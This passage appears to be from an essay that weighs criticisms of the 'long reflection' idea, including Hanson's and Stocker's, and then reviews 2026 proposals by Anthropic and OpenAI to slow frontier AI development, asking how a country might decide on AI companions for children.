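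Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects that ordinary life is full of irreversible change, because many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that a society could undo only with enormous difficulty. He thinks that preventing such change for centuries would take a world government, and that people would get used to a static world and come to see it as ideal. If ending the long reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. On this view, the long reflection is itself a transformative choice for a whole society. A generation raised in it might well give it 90 per cent approval, but that would not show that starting it had been right.

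Defenders of the long reflection have some good replies. In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion of the article, one participant argues that the reflection could permit changes that are hard to reverse and forbid only irreversible ones. Another answers that with enough effort people might reverse almost anything short of extinction, so the distinction does not settle much. Others would accept an endless reflection if the alternative were human extinction, or suggest a decades-long moratorium on the most powerful AI.

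The critics also doubt that people who reflected for long enough would agree. Stocker draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who thought that genuine values can conflict irreconcilably. Classical and Christian ideals both have much to recommend them, and two thousand years of argument have not combined them into one. If several good ways of organising a society exclude one another, the country would still have to choose among them after the reflection. The philosophers would also be influenced by their own society. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, they might defend whatever theirs depended on.

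Stocker considers whether a powerful enough computer could do all the reflecting in a few days. This would avoid most of the losses from waiting, but humanity would still have to survive and avoid irreversible mistakes until someone built the computer. Whoever built it would also have to choose its starting values, just as someone had to define the ideal Ana.

These objections are strong against a pause of thousands of years, but much weaker against a country putting off one irreversible step for a decade while the rest of life goes on. The country would not need everyone to agree in the end. It could try companions in a few towns, ask the 60 per cent what they fear, and then vote again.

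### What a slower pace of AI development would buy

AI companies are now discussing a much shorter delay. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong and give society time for public deliberation. In that time a country could debate and vote on AI companions before they were in every home, but it could not watch a single child grow up with one. Slower progress on new models also would not stop companies from selling companions built on existing ones. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Donald Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei rejects a complete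 stop in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), partly because of the benefits people would lose. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its newest model by at least six weeks, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. According to the same report, outside researchers had recently estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Within hours of Amodei's announcement, OpenAI proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI may become, as UA.News reported in *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Both companies' proposals concern how capable and safe AI systems become, so a country that wanted to decide whether its children should grow up with AI companions would need separate rules.
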